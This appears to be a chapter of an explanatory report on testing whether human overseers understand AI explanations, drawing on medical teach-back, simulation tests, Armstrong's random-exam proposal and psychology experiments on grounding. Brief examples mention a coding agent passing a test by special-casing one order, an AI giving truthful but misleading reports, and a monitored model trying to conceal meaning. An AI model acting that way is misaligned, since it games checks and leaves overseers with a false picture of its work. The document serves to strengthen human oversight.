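The easiest test is to ask overseers how well they understood, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. A low rating is probably informative, since few people pretend to be confused, but a high rating is weaker evidence. In *Does that make sense?*, a talk on communication in medicine, Coleman (2026) warns that closed questions like the title tend to get a "yes" even from confused patients. A nod, an "OK", or silence after "Do you have any questions?" can mislead a doctor in the same way. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, some patients wrongly say "yes" because they think they understand, and others because they are embarrassed to admit that they don't.

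People's ratings of their own understanding do carry some information. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, asked 275 Romanian adults to read a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, answer eight multiple-choice questions about it and rate their own understanding. The average rating was 4.22 out of 5 and the average score was 6.81 out of 8. Ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.35, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they ranked people identically. People who felt they understood more tended to score higher, but the relation was too weak for a manager to use such ratings to pick out reviewers who had misread something. The participants were volunteers reading about an imaginary procedure, so the relation may be different when people have a real decision to make.

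### Teach-back

Clinicians use teach-back to get better evidence than a "yes". It has four steps:

1. The clinician explains, then says something like "I want to make sure I've explained things clearly". *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* calls this a framing statement. It puts the burden on the explainer, which may reduce the patient's embarrassment.
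2. The patient restates the information in their own words.
3. The clinician explains any missing or mistaken part again, in different words.
4. The patient restates it again, and the two repeat the cycle until the restatement is right.

For a practical skill such as using an inhaler, the patient can demonstrate it instead, which clinicians call show-back.

In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) compared 239 patients who left a Dutch emergency department in the usual way with 244 whose nurse added a teach-back. A researcher then asked the patients about their diagnosis, their treatment, their follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back. In the usual group, 49.0% had a gap in at least one of these topics, compared with 11.9% in the teach-back group. Two to four days later,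 the figures were 53.1% and 34.1%. The teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds.

These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the hospital treated one group after the other instead of assigning patients at random, and the researcher asked about the same four topics that the patients had just rehearsed with the nurse. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It reports moderate-certainty evidence that programmes including teach-back help caregivers give children the right dose of medicine, but only low-certainty evidence that they improve knowledge. Many of the programmes also included aids such as pictograms or dosing syringes, so the trials can't isolate the effect of teach-back.

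Teach-back, in which overseers restate an explanation and have their mistakes corrected, both tests their understanding and improves it. Only the first restatement should count as the test, because everyone passes after enough corrections. Passing shows that an overseer can reproduce what the explanation conveyed, but the explanation may still be false. An overseer who fails may have misunderstood or forgotten the explanation, or may be bad at putting things into words.

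### Knowing how a system works and knowing what to do

A reviewer who can restate an explanation may still not know what to do with it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how". Each can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by counting down from 99. A person with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while one with deep comprehension notices that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness.

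Comprehension and enabledness usually grow together, but a person can have one without the other. Self-taught programmers may write correct stopping conditions without being able to explain much of the theory, and someone who knows a lot about spinning wheels and fibres may still be unable to spin a stable thread. Buschmeier and colleagues recommend different tests for each. Asking for a summary can reveal shallow comprehension, but testing flexible enabledness requires people to use what they know in a changed situation. Buschmeier and colleagues also expect people to misjudge their own comprehension more than their own enabledness. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure this, but it is plausible because people who try to do something tend to find out whether they can.

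An overseer who is supposed to intervene needs both comprehension and enabledness. The payment reviewer shows comprehension by saying that repeated charges carry the original reference number, and enabledness by choosing a test that could expose a fault in the change.

### Predicting what the model will do

In a simulation test, people predict a model's output on new or altered cases. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes" with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. The user should then expect a "yes" for starfish too. If the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the user about how it behaves, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

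Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test in two phases. In the first, participants saw a yes/no question, the answer of a "robot" (a language model) and an altered version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" They predicted the robot's answer to the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its original answer. Participants were instructed to predict what the robot would say, regardless of their own beliefs.

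*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) states the same design formally. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *e* the explanation and *x′* the altered input. The predictor first makes predictions from (*x*, *y*, *x′*) and then from (*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*). The explanation's benefit is the accuracy of the second set minus that of the first.

The first phase is a pre-test, which measures how well overseers predict answers before they read an explanation. Without it, a high score could be misleading. If overseers predict 80% of answers correctly after reading an explanation but already predicted 75% correctly before, the explanation added only five points. In Hong and Roth's study, one AI judge correctly predicted 62.7% of the answers to one kind of altered question before it had any explanation. A pre-test can itself improve later answers, because people get a second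 look at the question. A careful experiment therefore includes a group that gets the second look without an explanation.

People can also score well by assuming that the model will repeat its original answer, as long as most of the alterations leave that answer unchanged. Hong and Roth therefore count how often judges repeat the original answer, with a separate count for cases in which that answer was wrong. A test designer can make the shortcut useless by choosing alterations that change the model's answer half the time.

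Forcing a prediction on every case also hides whether overseers know when they can't tell. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) allows the answer "cannot infer" and evaluates explanations on precision, which is how often people predict correctly when they feel able to predict, and generality, which is whether the explanation helps with many inputs beyond the original. Suppose an overseer answers "can't tell" on 8 of 20 cases and predicts 9 of the other 12 correctly. They are right on 75% of the cases they attempted but only 45% of all cases. Both figures matter because an overseer who knows that they can't tell can run a check, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to.

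Predictions of free text need looser scoring because nobody can predict the exact words. A reader who learns that a model's news summaries always include the key event can predict that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but not the wording. For a coding agent, it makes more sense to ask the overseer to predict what the finished program will do than which lines the agent will write.

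An overseer who passes a simulation test has an accurate picture of the model's behaviour on the cases tested. The explanation may still be unfaithful, since a false account of the model's reasons can lead to the right prediction. An overseer who fails has either misread a good explanation or correctly understood a bad one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Finding errors and choosing between models

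Some tests measure whether overseers can find errors, which is part of their job. The tester puts known errors into some of the AI's outputs or explanations, mixes these with correct ones and records which ones the overseer accepts. Overseers who catch the errors may have used their own knowledge and ignored the explanations, so another group should look for the same errors without explanations. The tester must also count false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Overseers who know that errors are coming will probably search harder than usual, so a good score may not carry over to their normal work.

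Another test is to show people the outputs and explanations of two models and ask which model they would use. The tester knows which is better from results that the participants haven't seen. Both models should give the same answers on the examples shown, so that participants can tell them apart only by their explanations. For instance, two coding agents might fix the same bug, one by finding its cause and the other by adding an exception for the one order used in the software test.

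A correct choice between two models suggests that the overseer can tell good reasons from bad ones, at least for that pair, but a guess would be right half the time. A well-written explanation can also make the worse model look better. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

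### Predicting the effect of removing a reasoning step

The tests above check explanations against answers and errors. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, instead tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning text. They split the text into sentences, which they call steps, and chose one as the target. They then removed an earlier step, kept all the others and made the model write the target again. The target *s_t* causally depends on the earlier step *s_c* if the model, *M*, now writes something with a different meaning:

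*s_c* → *s_t* if and only if *M*(*q*, all steps before *s_t*) ≉ *M*(*q*, the same steps without *s_c*)

Here *q* is the original question and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers turned off random variation in the model's output so only the removal could change the result. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new targets from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the rest.

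Participants saw a target step in a model's reasoning and had to pick the one of four earlier steps that would change the target if removed. They could also see what the target would become. In one example, the model must work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts to plan its approach instead of listing the facts. A reader might instead choose the earlier step that restates the numbers. Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

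Someone who passes this test can identify a sentence that the model's next words depended on. This comes closer to testing faithfulness than any simulation test does, but the test's definition of a cause misses some influences. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing because the other remains, so neither counts as a cause. James's 60 metres also appear in the original question, which may be why removing the restated numbers had no effect. The test also covers only one step at a time, and a reader could fail it and still predict the final answer correctly.

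### When test results do not carry over to real decisions

Predicting an AI's decision is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the work people will actually do. Buçinca and colleagues checked whether results on such a task carry over to that work. In their proxy experiment, 183 people looked at 24 pictures of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In a separate experiment, 102 people made that judgment themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Its explanations showed similar meals for half of the pictures and listed the ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

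In the proxy task, participants predicted the AI equally well whether its explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and most of them preferred the similar meals. When they made their own decisions, most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. When it was right, the figures were close, at 81% and 78%. Participants rated their understanding of the AI about the same with both.

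How well people predicted the AI and how well they said they understood it gave no basis for choosing between the explanations, but people making real decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task of predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can skip it and accept the advice.

The researchers found a similar effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the examples of similar meals, as in the proxy task, possibly because talking made them pay more attention. The researchers repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. But the participants were online workers judging pictures of food, so the choice between examples and lists may be different for expert reviewers.

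### Scoring the answers

Raw scores on multiple-choice tests overstate understanding because people can guess. If *p* is the share of questions someone gets right and *c* is the share a guesser would get right on average, the chance-corrected score is

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Suppose an overseer gets 14 of 20 four-choice questions right. The share of right answers, *p*, is 0.70, the share expected from guessing, *c*, is 0.25, and the corrected score is 0.60. If the questions were yes/no, *c* would be 0.50 and the same 14 right answers would give a corrected score of 0.40.

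Guessers are also more likely to pass a short test. If the pass mark is 50%, someone guessing at random on four-choice questions passes a 20-question test about 1.4% of the time and a 4-question test about 26% of the time.

A tester can compare felt and tested understanding by measuring how often overseers wrongly believe they have understood. Suppose an overseer reads 40 explanations, says "understood" for 32 of them and fails the test on 12 of those. The rate of false belief is 12/32, or 37.5%. The other eight explanations don't count because the overseer said they didn't understand them.

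Lucky guesses can inflate this rate. If each test were a single yes/no question, an overseer who had misunderstood would still get it right half the time, so 12 failures would suggest about 24 misunderstandings and a real rate of about 75%.

Decisions to accept or reject an AI's work need two scores, one for correct work and one for faulty work. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty:

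| | Correct changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Reviewer B | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% |

Reviewer A approves everything, so provides no oversight. Reviewer B stops 16 of the 20 faulty changes but also rejects 16 good ones. Each makes 20 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is the same. Buçinca and colleagues' results show the same problem. With an AI that is right three quarters of the time, their participants' scores average about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists, which hides the 15-point difference on bad advice.

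### Armstrong's random exam

An AI that knows which questions an overseer will be asked can teach them only those answers. In a 2017 blog post, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an exam that discourages this. He wanted a way to reward an AI for giving a person real understanding, because a true statement can still be misleading or incomprehensible. For example, an AI might truthfully report that a plan will reduce cancer but omit that it would do so by killing everyone.

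The exam uses two AIs and works as follows:

1. Both AIs start with the same probabilities about the subject, called the prior, *P*.
2. The designers select a huge pool of *N* yes/no questions that are each close to 50–50 according to *P*. The pool also contains the negation of every question, so exactly half of the right answers are "yes".
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its probabilities to *P′* and explains what it has learned to the person. It does not know which question will come up.
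4. A random draw picks one question from the pool. The second AI puts the question into words that the person can understand. It knows only *P*, and it has no contact with the person.
5. The person answers "yes" or "no". Both AIs receive a reward if the answer is right.

The second AI is there because the formal questions may be too technical for a person to read. It must not have access to the answers, or its wording could reveal them. The balanced pool stops the first AI from advising the person to answer "no" every time.

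Memorising answers achieves little when the pool is large. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 questions and the person memorises the answers to 200. A randomly drawn question has a 2% chance of being one of those 200, and otherwise the person guesses, so the expected score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%. To reach 75%, the person would have to memorise 5,000 answers. Recognising the negation of each memorised question as well would raise the score with 200 answers only to 52%. With a large pool, a rule for working out the answers is much easier to learn than the answers themselves, and Armstrong regards having such a rule as a sort of understanding.

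Testing the person after every explanation would be tedious, so the exam comes as a surprise with a small probability, ε. In an earlier post, *humans as a truth channel*, Armstrong suggests about one time in a thousand. The first AI can't tell when an exam will follow, so it has a reason to explain well every time. But at that rate, an overseer who reads 2,000 explanations answers about two questions. This may motivate an AI, but it provides almost no evidence of whether that overseer understands. A company that wants to measure its reviewers' understanding has to test them more often.

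Commenters on the post raised several objections, including that a pool of questions covering everything the AI knows would be mostly trivia, so a person could do well and still miss what matters most. Armstrong agreed. He suggested rewarding a third AI for writing questions that the first AI can answer but the person can't, and added that the details probably weren't right yet.

Armstrong later offered a partial answer in *Understanding the important facts* (2017). He proposed that a person understands the important facts about a situation if no short, informative statement would radically change their view of how good it is. Because true facts can mislead when presented in the worst light, he allows statements that do change the person's view, as long as further informative statements would change it back. This describes what the exam should cover, but designers would still need a way to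 find such statements.

The same commenter doubted that the two AIs could always share a prior. The designers could copy the first AI before it processes the new evidence and use the copy as the second AI. But if the first AI had since learned other things that the prior should include, the designers would need to reconstruct a state that had never existed. Armstrong thought this problem less serious because the goal was now clear and the rest was a matter of implementation, but his reply doesn't resolve the practical difficulty.

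Another commenter described how a person could pass the test without understanding. The first AI could have the person memorise a compressed code as a row of imagined objects, and the second AI could then word its question as "is the third object a warm colour?" In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong concedes that this might work but considers it fragile, because both AIs would have to know the exact sequence and designers might be able to make the AIs less certain about each other. He calls it a "big unknown" whether memorised data would beat real understanding when there are more than a billion questions.

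It is also hard to think of subjects in which a computer can generate a huge number of questions that people can understand, but code may be one. A script can generate thousands of sequences of orders, button presses and late bank replies, run each on a test copy of the shop, and record how many charges result. People can understand a question like "How many times does this customer pay?" without a second AI to translate it.

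### A test for the payment reviewer

The test below can follow an ordinary review of the payment change, after the reviewer clicks "approve" but before the change goes live. That way, the reviewer doesn't know during the review whether there will be a test. The company can test a random share of routine changes and every change that could cost customers a lot of money.

1. A colleague runs six cases on a test copy of the shop with a simulated bank and keeps the results hidden. The colleague also writes down what a careful reader of the agent's explanation would expect in each case.
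2. The reviewer closes the explanation and rates their understanding as sufficient or insufficient for approval.
3. The reviewer states in their own words which double charges the change prevents and which it doesn't.
4. The reviewer predicts how many charges the customer will pay in each case, or answers "can't tell".
5. The reviewer names one more check they would run, and a result that would make them withdraw their approval.

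The cases cover both versions of the payment example. In one, every new charge gets its own reference number, as the explanation suggests. In the other, the code builds the number from the card and the amount.

| Case | Charges if each new charge has its own number | Charges if the number comes from card and amount |
|---|---|---|
| One press, and the bank answers at once | 1 | 1 |
| One press, a late reply and one repeat | 1 | 1 |
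| One press, two late replies and two repeats | 1 | 1 |
| Two presses for one order | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate orders at the same price | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate orders at different prices | 2 | 2 |

Someone who guesses between one and two charges has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six cases right. The pass mark should be all six, because a lower one would let the original misreading through. If the explanation is accurate, a reviewer who thinks the change also covers double presses gets only that case wrong, and that is the case that will bring complaints from customers. A reviewer who answers "can't tell" has to go back to the code or the test system before the approval counts.

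The colleague compares each prediction with both the explanation and the hidden result. If the prediction conflicts with the explanation, the reviewer has probably misread the explanation. If the prediction fits the explanation but the test system gives a different result, the explanation has misled a reviewer who understood it. The colleague needs the first comparison because two mistakes can cancel out. If the number comes from the card and the amount, the reviewer who misread the explanation will correctly predict one charge for two presses, but for the wrong reason. Neither comparison shows whether the agent found its fix by trial and error, so the colleague would have to check the log for that.

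To test whether the agent's explanations help, the company can give the same cases to other reviewers who see only the task and the code. It can also plant known faults in some changes, block those changes from going live, and count how many faulty and how many correct changes its reviewers approve.

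## Experiments on people explaining things to each other

For decades, psychologists have tested how well people understand each other by having one person describe something and another act on the description. Because the researchers know the right result, they can count mistakes instead of relying on the listener's claim to have understood. They can also decide who may speak, which lets them measure what conversation adds.

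### Agreeing on names for odd figures

The best-known of these experiments uses tangrams, figures that are made of seven simple shapes and vaguely resemble people, animals or objects. They suit the purpose because they have no established names. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave both students in each of eight pairs the same 12 figures on cards and put a screen between them. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

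Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end said only "the ice skater". The pairs had an error rate of 2%.

Matchers did much of the early work, asking for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a doubtful "uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. A description and an "okay" were enough for only 18% of figures. By the last round, matchers asked for more detail on 3% of figures, and that shortest exchange was enough for 84%. The pairs followed the contribution model by working early on to find names they both accepted, which they could then rely on.

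Every pair could talk, so the experiment shows how people reach shared names but not whether they need conversation to do it. Practice may partly explain why the descriptions got shorter. Catchpole's doctoral thesis, *Interaction in dialogue* (2006), compared speakers who received replies with speakers who did not. Those with replies used fewer words overall. But when she counted only the speaker's first turn, replies made little or no difference to how much the descriptions shrank with repetition. If a coding agent's explanations to the same reviewer get shorter over a month, that alone is poor evidence that the reviewer has been following them.

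### Listeners who could not take part

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, also gave the tangram task to a third person, who heard the director and matcher talk but could not speak. All three began as strangers with the same background information. Overhearers who heard every word still matched the figures less accurately than the matchers did, and those who started listening in the third round did even worse.

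In Schober and Clark's explanation, a director and a matcher work on a description until it is good enough for that matcher. If the matcher recognises "the ice skater" at once, the pair moves on, even if an overhearer is still looking for it. The overhearer can't ask for more detail, such as which way the skater is facing.

People building Lego models from spoken instructions can do much worse when they can't reply to the person instructing them. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), directors explained how to copy ten models of six to eight blocks each. In one group, 14 pairs talked across a low barrier that hid the builder's blocks from the director. In another, ten directors recorded their instructions, knowing that a builder would work from the recording a week later. Those builders could stop and rewind the tape as often as they wanted.

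| | Builders who could talk to the director | Builders with a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a mistake | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks with a mistake | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Faulty models per pair, out of ten | 0 to 2 | 2 to 10 |
| Average time per model | 183 seconds | 245 seconds |

The best pair with a recording did only as well as the worst pair that could talk. With the least successful recording, the builder got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave that recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in the instructions. The directors had as much time as they liked to prepare, but without a builder to react, they didn't notice what they had left unclear.

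Another 14 pairs worked without the barrier, so the director could see the blocks. They made about as few mistakes as the pairs who could only talk, but took less than half as long. Builders would hold a block just above where they thought it belonged, and directors corrected them mid-sentence. On one model that the researchers timed closely, pairs spent 21% of their time checking finished steps when the blocks were hidden and 5% when they were visible. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

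The directors therefore got their most useful evidence from what builders did with the explanation. A coding agent would get similar evidence if it could see which test a reviewer chose to run. For instance, a reviewer who tests only a late bank reply may not have thought about customers who press "pay" twice. This evidence would be less clear than a misplaced block, since the reviewer may have other reasons for choosing a test.

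### Reading a log as an overhearer

*Grounding* needs someone who can respond, and a person reading an agent's log usually reads it too late to do so. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on how computers might model conversation, divides overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen in secret or at a later time. Speakers can take bystanders into account, but they do nothing to help eavesdroppers, who can only guess at what the speakers meant.

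An overseer who reads a log after the run is much like an eavesdropper. The agent wrote its notes to continue the task or to answer the developer who assigned it. A note such as "same problem as before, using the other approach" may be enough for the agent's next step, but not for a reader who doesn't know which problem or approach is meant. Reasoning text can have the same gaps.

A model that expects to be monitored is more like a speaker who knows about a bystander. Such a speaker can try to be clearer, but can also try to hide something. When Clark and Schaefer asked pairs to conceal their meaning from an overhearer, the overhearer could often still work out which object the pair meant. This result is mildly encouraging for monitoring, but two students hiding the name of a picture is a weak test of what a capable model could conceal.

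Unlike someone overhearing a live conversation, an overseer reading a log can stop, go back and search. But when Schober and Clark let some overhearers stop and restart a tape, it did not seem to help them, Catchpole reports. Rewinding didn't solve the problem for the Lego builders either. Rereading can help an overseer catch something they missed, but it can't supply information the writer left out.

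In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) asked outsiders to read transcripts of tangram games that other people had played by typed chat. Such transcripts are closer to a log than taped speech is. In one experiment, 60 people each read 60 transcripts in random order and picked the figure being described from a set of 12. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, so they understood much of what they read, though they did less well than the original players. Their accuracy depended more on the figure than on whether the transcript came from the first or last round.

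The researchers then chose ten games in which the players had developed unusual names, and gave each of 196 new readers all the transcripts from one game, in either the original order or a random one. Reading in order multiplied the odds of identifying a figure correctly by about 2.2, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.4. If someone reading in random order had a 50% chance of being right, someone reading in order would have about a 69% chance and an original player about 91%. The benefit of reading in order shrank in later rounds, but the benefit of having played did not clearly shrink.

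Boyce and colleagues warn that the players may have tried harder than the readers, but the result fits the earlier experiments. An overseer should read a log from the beginning where possible. They can expect to learn a lot from it, but probably less than someone who could ask questions during the run.

The overseer's task is also harder in one way than the outsiders' task in the tangram experiments. Outsiders only had to recognise which of the 12 pictures in front of them a phrase referred to. The payment reviewer has to notice that the agent's explanation doesn't cover double presses, without a list that includes this possibility. But the reviewer can run the code, which no overhearer could do.

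Outsiders can still understand more from overhearing a conversation than a monologue. Fox Tree found in 1999 that outsiders identified tangrams more accurately from recordings of a speaker talking with a listener than from those of a speaker alone, and Catchpole's experiments replicated this. One possible reason is that the listener asks for clarifications that outsiders also need. Another is that two people may describe the same figure differently, so an outsider who can't see a chicken in it may still see an ice skater. A team might therefore benefit from keeping a reviewer's questions to an agent and the agent's answers, rather than only a summary.

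### When reading works as well as tutoring

Tutoring allows a stricter test of conversation because researchers can give the same content to students who read and students who talk to a tutor. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) did this in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, which reports seven experiments on physics explained in words. A typical problem asks where a pumpkin will land if a runner moving at a steady speed throws it straight up. Some students spoke or typed with a human tutor, some used one of two computer tutors that conversed in ordinary language, and others studied written texts.

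The advantage of tutoring over reading depended on whether the material matched the students' preparation. When students who had never taken college physics worked on material meant for students who had, those with a tutor learned much more than those who read. When the material matched the students' preparation, the researchers found no reliable advantage for tutoring.

This qualifies the prediction that a one-shot explanation should leave more misunderstandings than a conversation about the same content. It also suggests that conversation isn't valuable in itself. A reviewer who knows the payment system well may learn as much from a clear description at the right level as from a conversation.

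One-shot instruction did much better with the physics texts than with the Lego recordings partly because the texts were written for study, while the Lego directors spoke off the cuff about shapes that are hard to describe. Clark and Krych point out that novelists and reporters get no immediate feedback and yet seem to be understood, apparently because they have learned to write and revise for readers who can't answer. A current AI model writes more like a practised author than like one of the Lego directors. However, it often doesn't know what a particular reviewer knows, and tutoring helped under that condition.

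Conversation also helps less if the explainer misses the evidence it produces. In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?*, Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) studied tutors teaching schoolchildren about the human circulatory system. The tutors could judge fairly well how much of the correct account a student had learned, but they were very poor at recognising the student's mistaken beliefs. For example, a student may think that blood travels from the heart around the body and straight back, with no separate trip to the lungs. A tutor listening for correct facts can hear several of them and miss that the student has the overall route wrong.

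A coding agent could make the same mistake. A reviewer who says "the bank now recognises repeated charges" may understand the fix correctly or may wrongly believe that it covers double presses. To find out which, the agent would have to ask about a case where the two readings lead to different answers. Teach-back has the same weakness when the person listening only ticks off the points the other person repeats.

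The explainer's choice of what to explain also matters, even when the learner can ask questions. In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) trained five assistants to teach the board game *Quarto!* to 104 students, who believed the assistants were fellow participants. Players take turns placing a piece chosen by their opponent on a grid, and try to complete a line of four that share a property such as height or colour. The assistants focused on the pieces and rules, focused on goals and strategy, or explicitly connected the two. Each conversation continued until the learner had no more questions.

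A questionnaire then tested comprehension and enabledness, which Buschmeier and colleagues describe as *knowing that* and *knowing how*. The three groups scored about the same on comprehension. The researchers tested enabledness with pictures of game situations, and learners who heard the connected explanation did better on this part than the other two groups combined (*p* = 0.030). The effect was small, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in scores.

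This result is tentative. When the researchers compared the three groups separately, the difference in enabledness was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.087), and answers to the six enabledness questions were not very consistent with each other. The rules explanations also averaged only 266 seconds, compared with 455 for the connected version and 514 for strategy. Length alone probably does not explain the difference in enabledness, because the strategy group had the longest explanations and did no better than the rules group.

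Terfloth and colleagues do not show whether talking works better than reading, because all their learners took part in a conversation. They do suggest that learners can end up knowing the same facts but differ in how well they use them. For the payment change, a connected explanation would be that each reference number stands for one attempt to charge the customer, so that the bank can recognise repeats of that attempt. From this, a reviewer can work out that a second press is a new attempt. That would be harder to work out from a list of edited files or a statement that the change "prevents duplicate charges".

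### False belief in understanding

A reviewer asks questions only if they notice that they need to, and people often don't notice. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) demonstrated this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

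The illusion was stronger for devices than for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. People retelling a plot usually notice when they lose track of it, but people who can see or name a device's parts can mistake that for knowing how the parts work together. Code reviewers seem prone to the same mistake, because they may recognise every function in a change without knowing what happens when two of them run at once. Researchers have since looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations.

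Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and took more moderate positions on the policy. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the work in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Ratings of understanding fell again, but people's positions did not become more moderate. An overseer who tries to explain a change may likewise discover a gap in their understanding and still approve the change. A company that asks for such explanations should therefore decide what a reviewer must do after finding a gap.

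Explainers have a similar illusion about how well their listeners understand. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, gave speakers ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man might have the gun, and told them which meaning to convey. The speakers said each sentence to a listener, who chose between the meanings. The speakers then judged whether the listener had understood, and often thought so when the listener had chosen the wrong meaning. People who overheard the sentences and knew the intended meaning did not overestimate in this way. The speakers seem to have thought their tone of voice made the meaning clearer than it did.

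The listeners in that experiment could not ask "who had the gun?", which would have settled the meaning in an ordinary conversation. The finding therefore applies most directly to one-shot explanations. It also gives a reason not to let the writer of an explanation be the only judge of its clarity. An experiment on human speakers can't show whether AI models also overestimate how well their readers understand them.

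Later experiments found such overestimates in both speakers and listeners. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau, Geipel, Keysar and colleagues, 2022), Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans who knew no Chinese had understood them, and the Americans also overestimated how much they had understood.

*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* reports that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent by more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Presumably they recognised many Spanish words and mistook this for understanding the whole message. An AI's explanation in plain, familiar words may mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the system in the same way. Simpler wording could then increase reviewers' confidence in their understanding more than it improves their performance on tests of it, although an experiment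 with foreign languages can only suggest this.

People may even feel that they understand something because somebody else does. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as glowing rocks. Participants who read that scientists had fully explained a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than those who read that scientists did not yet understand it, though neither group was told how it worked. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret, so it seems to depend on people believing they could get the explanation if they wanted it.

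Rabb, Han and Sloman (2021) found the same pattern with public policies in *How Others Drive Our Sense of Understanding of Policies*, which reports five experiments with 1,767 participants. Sloman and Rabb worked on both papers, so this is weaker support than an independent replication. Both papers also measured how well people said they understood, not what they did as a result.

This effect can occur often on a software team. When the payment agent reports that it has found the cause of the double charges, and its full log is one click away, the reviewer may feel that they understand the cause without opening the log. A colleague who sees the approval may then feel the same, because the reviewer seems to understand it.

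## Experiments on people and AI models building common ground

Researchers have recently given AI models the matching tasks that psychologists devised for people. In these tasks, a person and a model each have information the other lacks, so they can succeed only if one understands what the other writes.

### The Helper and Worker puzzle

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people in the UK each solve puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by typed chat. In each pair, the Helper saw a target pattern made of four tiles. The Worker had 24 tiles, many of them similar, and had to build the pattern without seeing it. Half of the participants were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board with each message from the Worker. The other Helpers had only the Worker's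 words. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same tiles in different arrangements, so reusing names for tiles that had worked in one puzzle could save effort in the next.

Pairs made an exact copy of the pattern more often when the Helper could see the board (*p* < 0.001). They did not get better from one puzzle to the next, with or without the shared view, although people who directed the model with a shared view used fewer words as they went on.

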